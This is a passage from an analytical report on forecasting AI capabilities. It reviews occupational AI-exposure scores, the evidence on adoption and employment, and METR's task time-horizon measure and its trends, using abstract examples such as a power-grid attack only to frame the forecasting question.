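A bigger problem with logs is that they depend on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't help, because it would only measure those users more precisely. Logs are also harder to use for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because AI companies try to block harmful requests. A task may be missing from the logs because the company blocked it rather than because the model couldn't do it.

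BLS now combines five exposure scores. Three are theoretical and come from Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had an older OpenAI model apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two are based on Claude and Copilot usage. BLS converts each score into a percentile rank, takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

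The five scores are not independent, which limits how much combining them can reduce the influence of any one method's quirks. Two of the theoretical scores use the same rubric, and the median of three scores always falls within the range of those two. The Claude score also uses the 2023 ratings as a filter. Percentile ranks also discard the overall level. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every rank and category would stay the same. BLS warns that the categories are relative and are not forecasts of employment.

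### How far the scores agree

The two most closely correlated measures in Epoch AI's comparison were a 2018 version of the score by Felten and colleagues and a rating of "suitability for machine learning" by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They shared only 8% of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The comparison did not include the Eloundou ratings because the data were not yet public.

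Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared exposure scores across 773 occupations. The Eloundou ratings by GPT-4 and the 2021 score by Felten and colleagues had a correlation of 0.86. Webb's score had almost no correlation with either (−0.03 and 0.03).

The agreement may not show that the scores measure AI exposure. Rai also compared them with simple indices of how much mental and manual ability each job requires. The Felten score had a correlation of 0.85 with the mental index and −0.91 with the manual one, and the Eloundou score had correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. Rai concludes that both scores largely relabel how much a job depends on thinking rather than physical work. Webb's score does not have this problem, since its correlation with the mental index was only 0.13, but Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures AI exposure either.

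In defense of the two scores, language models are better at desk work than at bricklaying, so any accurate score would look much like a measure of cognitive content. But forecasters already know that chatbots can't lay bricks. The 19,000 task ratings would be more useful if they could separate one kind of desk work from another.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a new exposure score, for which three language models rated nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks. Its correlation with the Eloundou score is 0.91 to 0.92, depending on which model did the rating. Among the tasks left after a "physical gate" removes work that needs a body, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. Some drop is inevitable once the easy cases are removed, particularly because the Eloundou score can take only three values for a task. Still, much of the overall agreement seems to be about which tasks are physical.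 Planning a cyberattack and designing a biological experiment on paper are both mental work, so these scores offer little help in predicting which one AI will be able to do first.

### Scores that go stale

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings, which are based on a model that could take in 2,000 words. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls these ratings fixed snapshots and estimates that the best models have gained about 33 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4, which scored 126. Even the BLS categories from August 2026 rely on theoretical scores based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier.

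Newer models disagree about exposure, so updating the scores with one makes the result depend on which model is chosen. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same tasks and rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10% exposed if GPT-4 does the rating, just over 50% if GPT-5 does and 80% if Claude does. Progress since 2023 can explain why the newer models give higher ratings than GPT-4, but not why GPT-5 and Claude, which are about equally recent, differ so much from each other.

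Even a single model can be inconsistent. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi report in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that over 20% of labels changed when they altered only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When they gave the models facts about each workplace, news articles and research, the figure fell below 1.6%, although a model can also give the same wrong label every time.

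In their later study, Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for 2026. The hypothetical AI in the rubric can now browse the web and use office software, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do. Seven models then rated every task. Without background material, they rated average exposure a third above the 2023 level. When given that material and told to break each task into steps, they rated it about a tenth below. Although AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, a forecaster comparing ratings from the two years could conclude that exposure had risen or fallen, depending on the prompt. Exposure scores from different years can show a trend only if researchers keep the raters and the prompt the same.

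### Rankings without dates

Exposure scores rank occupations, but they include neither dates nor a scale of difficulty that a forecaster could use to estimate dates. Eloundou and colleagues say they make no predictions about when language models will develop or when people will adopt them.

The labels can't be used to predict when a task's exposure will change, because they record only whether the task meets the threshold for E1, not how close it is. Suppose AI cuts the time for one task by 45% and cannot help with another at all. Both are labeled E0 and add nothing to the score, although a slightly better model could move the first task to E1 next month.

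The score also doesn't measure whether AI can do a task alone, which may be what the forecaster cares about. If all six of the grid operator's tasks became E1, the operator would have the highest possible score of 1. AI would then at least halve the time a person needs for each task, but it might still be unable to finish any of them alone. To attack the grid without human help, AI would have to complete a long series of steps, and a forecaster would need to know how long a series it can manage.

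## Exposure scores compared with adoption and employment

Researchers have tested exposure scores by checking whether people in occupations ranked as more exposed were more likely to start using AI, and whether jobs and pay in those occupations then changed. A score that predicts use well could still predict job losses badly, because someone who uses AI every day may keep the same job at the same salary.

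### Who uses AI at work

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. Of these workers, 12% said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. Henseke measured exposure with an index that applies the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to tasks from an OECD skills survey instead of O*NET. Among the least exposed fifth of workers, 1.5% used AI, compared with almost 25% of the most exposed fifth.

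Part of this difference comes from who holds the exposed jobs. Among people of the same age, sex and country, those in jobs with exposure one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an occupation and the average) were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The figure fell to 6.6 points once Henseke allowed for education and computer use, and to 4.9 after further adjustments for industry, workplace size and employment status. Even 4.9 points is a lot when only 12% of workers use AI.

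The link between exposure and AI use also varied by country. It was strongest where many people work at a computer nearly all day. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Within an occupation, the link was stronger for graduates, for people whose work involves a lot of problem-solving, and for people with a say in how their workplace runs. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation. A chatbot can do much the same things in Portugal as in Luxembourg, where about a quarter of workers used AI, so these are differences in diffusion and provide little evidence about capability reach.

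The American evidence is weaker. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) combined five exposure scores into one and compared it with the share of workers in each occupation who reported using AI in a 2024 survey. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation was 0.28. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) Some of the gap between this and the European result is probably noise, because Henseke's fifths average over many workers, while a survey may reach only a handful of people in a detailed occupation. But Ogut and Yin expected only a moderate correlation, since workers may not yet use a technology that suits their job.

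### Right order, wrong sizes

*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure measures with each occupation's share of conversations with Claude, across 586 occupations. The rank correlations were fairly good, between 0.49 and 0.64. Ordinary correlations, which also depend on the sizes of the differences, were only 0.22 to 0.36, so no measure explained more than 13% of the variance in use.

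An exposure score can rank occupations correctly by AI use and still predict their shares of that use poorly. Suppose five occupations have exposure scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and account for 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 90% of all AI use. The two orders match, so the rank correlation is 1. But the best straight line through the data explains only about 53% of the variance. It predicts 56% for the top occupation instead of 90%, and an impossible −16% for the bottom one.

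Real use is similarly lopsided. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of Claude use, and the most exposed tenth of occupations for about 45%. Use by computer programmers was more than 11 standard deviations above what their exposure predicted. Use by payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries was well below prediction, despite their high exposure scores. Adhikari's explanation is that a programmer's work is already text that can be pasted into a chatbot, while clerks work inside rigid software and under compliance rules. The analysis doesn't test this explanation, but it seems plausible.

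Some of this is unavoidable because of how the scores are built. The Eloundou score counts tasks and cannot exceed 1, and a task counts the same whether AI cuts the time it takes by half or by 99%. Use has no such limit, since one programmer may ask AI for help a hundred times a day while someone in an equally exposed job may never ask.

The 13% figure measures how well a straight line fits, and a steep curve would probably fit better. But a forecaster can't get the shape of that curve from the exposure score. She would have to estimate it from data on use, which she wanted the score to replace.

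The logs are also an imperfect record of who uses AI. Each conversation counts towards an occupation based on its subject, so a teenager's coding question counts towards programmers. Claude's customers also lean heavily towards computing. Of Adhikari's seven measures, the one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot had the lowest rank correlation with Claude use, at 0.49, so logs from one company's assistant are apparently no better than other measures at predicting use of another's.

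### Frey and Osborne's ranking after the fact

Frey and Osborne published their probabilities of automation in 2013. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares them with employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's probability | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in annual wages |
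|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| 30% to just under 70% | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Under 30% | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as the ranking implies, but the high-risk ones lost less than the moderate ones because of a single occupation, people who work as models. Frey and Osborne gave this occupation a 98% probability of automation, but its employment rose by 131%, and the average counts every occupation equally, regardless of size. Without this occupation, the high-risk average is about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. The ranking therefore separated fairly safe occupations from the rest, but among those with a probability above 30%, a higher probability did not go with larger losses.

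When employment falls in an occupation with a high score, the cause can be something other than automation. Frey and Osborne's predictions for telemarketers and switchboard operators look impressive, since they put both above 95% and employment fell by 51% and 47% respectively. But employment also fell by 42% for roofers' helpers, another high-risk occupation, while it rose by 5% for roofers themselves. It's hard to believe that machines took over the helpers' work on that scale. The averages for each group include such falls along with the real successes.

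The 70 occupations come from the 40 that rank highest and the 40 that rank lowest on Microsoft's Copilot-based score, so the sample is not random and leaves out the middle of the range. Broady and colleagues found that employment had grown by about 4% in the highest-ranked occupations and shrunk by about 1% in the lowest-ranked. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a high score predicted job losses. The comparison is not a true test of forecasting, because the conversations behind the score date from 2024, but it supports their conclusion that such scores are better at indicating where work will be reorganised than where jobs will be lost.

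### Hiring of young workers

Stable employment totals can hide large changes for a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such changes in payroll records from ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings on the Eloundou rubric. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth by about 4%. They conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

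Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting value of 100). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

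The headline figure is calculated differently in the two versions, so comparing them can give a misleading picture of the trend. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline after controlling for firm-level shocks, which keeps a company shrinking for its own reasons from distorting the result. The 19% figure has no such control. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say the estimates with firm controls still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

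The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures became rarer in all jobs and fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones, so they did not cause the gap. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly work with Claude on a task. Exposure scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of use. An E1 label means that AI can halve the time a task takes, but the employer might respond by hiring half as many people or by selling twice as much.

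The strongest reason for doubt is education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth, and repeated the estimate after allowing for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjusted for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −19 points |
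| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Working from home | −15 | −19 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −6 |
| All three | −8 | −5 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work hardly changes the gap, but adjusting for education removes half or more of it. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant in either sample. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at what a degree teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that either is possible, but they found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against education as the whole explanation.

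The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. The 19% may therefore not apply to all young Americans.

### Studies that find little or no effect

In *AI and Jobs*, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that between 2022 and early 2025 the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force in greater numbers or moving to less exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the score by Felten and colleagues for most of the analysis, but repeated it with four others. On two of the five scores, both of which rely on a language model's ratings, unemployment among the most exposed had risen by 0.2 to 0.3 points relative to everyone else.

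These results conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. Surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job as a programmer is not counted as an unemployed programmer. If firms adjust by hiring fewer beginners, unemployment rates by occupation are a poor way to detect the change. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared more and less exposed young workers and recent graduates and found unemployment rising slowly for all of them, but their data end in early 2025.

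A newer study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), avoids part of this problem by counting all recent graduates, whatever their occupation. It found no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers. The study did find some evidence that unemployment was related to whether an occupation's work could be done remotely. Graduates who couldn't get exposed jobs may have found other work, which wouldn't change their unemployment but would leave them worse off if it paid less.

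The most direct evidence on the effects of using AI comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to administrative records. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reports no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations and rules out average effects above 1%. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, and little of that saving translated into higher pay.

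Later versions reach the same conclusion with a looser bound. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. Yet two years after launch, it rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours. A revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* adds that the result holds for heavy users and for early-career jobs. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, people who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, but there were too few of them to change average earnings.

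The Danish studies test the effect of adoption, and the exposure scores only indirectly, because all 11 occupations are exposed. They compare workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't, so they would miss the change if AI led every employer in an occupation to hire fewer juniors, including employers that hadn't adopted chatbots. The two-year bound also extends only to about the end of 2024, while the American gap was still widening in 2026. Denmark and the United States differ in other ways too, so it is quite possible that both results are right.

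### The pandemic hiring boom

Any study that compares exposed and unexposed occupations has to account for the employment shifts of 2020 and 2021. Exposed occupations are mostly desk jobs, which gained employment relative to in-person jobs when professional work went remote. Some later relative decline would therefore be likely even without ChatGPT, as firms that had overhired cut back and in-person work recovered.

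Ogut and Yin used US census survey data on 8.9 million worker-years from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The estimate depended heavily on the exposure score used, ranging from −0.262 with exposure ratings by Claude to +0.023 with Webb's patent-based score. The combined score gave −0.239, which looks like a clear decline.

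When Ogut and Yin left out 2020 and 2021, their estimate became +0.042, with a standard error of 0.114, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relation between exposure and employment averaged −0.35 before 2020, jumped to 0.94 in 2020 and was still 0.56 in 2021. A simple average of five years at −0.35 and those two pandemic years is about −0.04, so including the pandemic raises the baseline by about 0.3. This is more than the whole apparent decline, which is why the decline disappears when those years are left out. Ogut and Yin therefore do not interpret their estimate as an effect of AI. AI may still have had an effect, because the margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate fall.

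Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a reasonable answer for their own data. They report that exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others by November 2022, so the later decline took young workers below that level. A correction of pandemic hiring should also end eventually, but the gap was still growing in mid-2026. Ogut and Yin's data cannot settle this because they stop in 2024 and the main estimate covers all workers aged 16 to 64.

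Pandemic over-hiring could explain the early part of the decline. Firms that hired too many juniors in 2021 might have hired unusually few for the next year or two, which would push employment below its old level. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* notes that the February 2026 version of the payroll study itself linked declines before 2024 more to the wider economy than to AI. The widening since then is harder to explain by over-hiring.

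### Exposure as a forecast of diffusion

Defenders of exposure scores can argue that most of these tests are unfair because the scores were never meant as forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when people would adopt language models, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar warning about its categories. Equitable Growth goes further and calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement, because no evidence yet exists to check them against.

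There is little evidence that exposure scores predict changes in jobs or pay, but there is better evidence that they predict use. In both the European survey and the usage logs, the scores did much better than chance. A forecaster can use a score to make a useful rough ranking of which occupations will take up AI first, especially if she also knows who works at a computer all day. She can't use it to estimate how much sooner those occupations will take up AI, or how much more they will use it.

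If exposure scores measure only potential, low AI use in an exposed occupation can never count against them, because use may rise once software improves or employers become more willing to try it. The remaining test is whether AI succeeds at tasks the scores rate as unexposed, which can't be determined from employment figures or surveys of who uses AI.

For the same reason, the absence of job losses is weak evidence about what AI can do. Danish employers adopted chatbots and reorganised work around them, but pay and hours did not change. A forecaster who waits for employment to fall before concluding that AI can do a task might reach that conclusion years late.

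The delay may also be shorter for the people she worries about, because a criminal working alone doesn't have old software or a compliance department to deal with. If Adhikari is right, those are the reasons payroll clerks use AI less than their exposure predicts.

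## The length of tasks AI can complete

An attack on a power grid involves many steps, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete them all. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a task AI can complete on its own. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in only ten minutes.

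### From test results to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the paper that introduced the measure. It collects 170 tasks in software engineering and related research, each scored by a program. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

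They then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average on which one very slow person has little effect. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves instead. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

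For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. With natural logarithms, the formula means that the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

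An invented model with these results shows how the fit works:

| Human time | Successes in 15 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of the time a task takes a human halves the model's odds of success, so β is 1. The odds are even at two hours, so the model's time horizon is two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task.

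The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), which is 30 minutes here. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. They had too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates as high as 95%.

METR warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. If the invented model had succeeded on six of its 15 eight-hour attempts instead of three, the fitted curve would be flatter. The 50% horizon would rise to about 2.8 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to about 23 minutes, even though the model did no worse on short tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different statistical model, estimates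 that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Forecasters who need to know when AI will be reliable should therefore be careful with the 80% figures.

Models seem to solve some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a model succeeds on half its attempts at the same task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. An attacker who can keep trying therefore gains less from extra attempts than the 50% rate suggests. Ten independent attempts with a 50% chance each would almost guarantee at least one success, but ten attempts at a task the model can't do would all fail.

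### The measured trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). It was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR calculated the horizons without using release dates, so its method did not assume the exponential growth it observed.

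Later estimates are faster:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, new and harder tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

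The table is good evidence that growth has been faster since 2023 than before, but it gives little support for a further speed-up in 2026. The usual headline doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so the decline from one to the next doesn't by itself show steady acceleration. The November 2026 figure also implies slower growth than the January estimate for models since 2024.

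The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The researchers also tested AI on tasks that call for judgment, where it did worse. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

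Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason to expect this difference. The three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so progress may have sped up only on these tasks.

### A revised set of tasks

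In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and the software that runs the tests. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total to 228, and then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

Revising the tasks widened the measured gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though neither model had changed. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, and on the revised tasks it was 59 times as long. OpenAI released the two models 21 months apart, so the doubling time implied by this pair fell from about 159 days to 109.

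METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Most of the new estimates are within the old error bars. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

The change of software mattered less, but GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher with the old software, perhaps because its prompts and tools happened to suit them. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new.

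The revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with six of the original 14, and METR estimated the other times. The new tasks narrowed the error bars for the best models, but these are calculated as if the human times were exact, so they don't account for any errors in METR's estimates.

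### When the hard tasks run out

The revised tasks were barely hard enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported METR's first estimate, 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. By March the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

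The estimate probably fell because METR had corrected an error in its statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the error concerned regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Small statistical choices like this affect the estimates more as models approach the limit of the test.

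The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it because METR had enough shorter tasks to rule out a horizon of three hours, but few long enough to rule out 60 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper end of the interval therefore depends on a few results.

The later figure of 27 hours shows how imprecise the 12-hour estimate was. If the horizon had been 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. If it had started at 5.3 hours, the low end of the estimate's interval, it would have reached about 30. So Opus 4.6's true horizon may have been well below 12 hours, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take people just as long. Either way, a forecaster can't treat the two estimates as points on the same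 curve.

METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours, more than all the timed human work in the original study, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR could save that money by estimating the times, but the horizon is meaningful because it is based on measurements of how long people take.

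### Why the slope is more secure than the level

A doubling time depends only on the ratio between horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be doubled, but the ratio between this year's best model's horizon and last year's would be the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly point out that tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so choosing easier ones raises the estimates for all models together.

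*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) uses METR's data to test how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the error bars on the time horizons by 14%. People also differ in speed. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

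The measured length of a task can depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

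Failed human attempts are another source of error. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute, and METR ignored the failures when calculating task length. A task that most people fail and the rest finish in an hour therefore counts as a one-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The human failure rate also makes a model's 50% success rate look more respectable, since the paid professionals did only slightly better, although some of them may have given up.

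Errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and the horizon would be growing faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Such an error distorts a short trend more than a long one. Suppose METR's shortest ratings are correct, but tasks it rates at eight hours would take a typical professional 16. Progress from one minute to eight hours is about nine doublings. The correction adds a tenth doubling, which shortens the doubling time by about 10%. Progress from one hour to eight is only three doublings, so if the one-hour ratings are correct, the same correction adds a fourth doubling and shortens the doubling time by 25%. The seven-month doubling time for 2019–2025 is therefore much more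 reliable than any estimate of how fast the horizon has grown in the past year or two. The January revision fits this pattern, since it moved GPT-4 and GPT-5 in opposite directions and changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity by estimating how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

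METR's formula fits a straight line through this flat stretch, which makes some of its horizons inaccurate for models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes. As a side effect, METR's published trend almost exactly matches Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of the models' *ability*, once they rescale those estimates to fit the same chart. METR may have measured ability well while slightly mislabelling it as time. The match is also consistent with Lewis's suggestion that steady gains in ability appear as exponential gains in hours.

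Extending the trend is still risky. The reanalysis that cast doubt on the 80% horizons also fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest METR tasks they studied. Difficulty could again rise little with task length, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons would then rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

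### Long tasks made of short ones

Cotra gives a reason to expect such a flattening. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is nearly impossible to divide among people because each action depends on everything that came before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts still affect one another. A month-long project may benefit from a written design and from being divided, and organisations nearly always split projects of several years among teams. Very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones.

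Her comparison is a school arithmetic test with a hundred 30-second questions. The test takes 50 minutes, but no part of it is harder than a single question. A pupil who gets each answer right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of a perfect paper. If the pupil checks the answers and catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, that chance rises to 99%. Checking lets the pupil do a much longer test without learning any more arithmetic.

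If large software projects are like this, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Some copies of the model would divide up the work and others would complete the parts, using written records in place of a shared memory. The horizon would grow without limit even though the hardest step would be no more difficult. Cotra already sees signs of this. By early 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler and a web browser, projects that would take one person weeks or months, although the results were imperfect and the goals were unusually well specified.

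She thinks the division of labour probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, including things that nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without this understanding might itself be a two-month task. This objection seems strong for projects whose goals change along the way, but weaker for those with a fixed goal and a clear test of success. AI can also keep far more records than a human team would tolerate.

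One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, instead of how long one person would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a week would then count as a week, even if it would take one person a year. Cotra notes that the two measures have been very similar so far, because METR's tasks were too short to divide. If they now diverge, the solo measure could grow faster than exponentially even if the team measure keeps its old pace. A forecaster who saw only the solo measure might conclude that AI research had suddenly sped up.

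How close a model is to being able to attack the power grid depends on how the attack divides into steps, as well as on its total length. Suppose an attack would take one expert 500 hours, and the model has a 27-hour horizon. If the attack consists of 50 separate ten-hour jobs, each with a clear sign of success, the model may be much closer than the total suggests. If one of the steps requires 60 hours of sustained original thinking, the attack may be about as far out of reach as the total suggests.

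### Horizons in other domains

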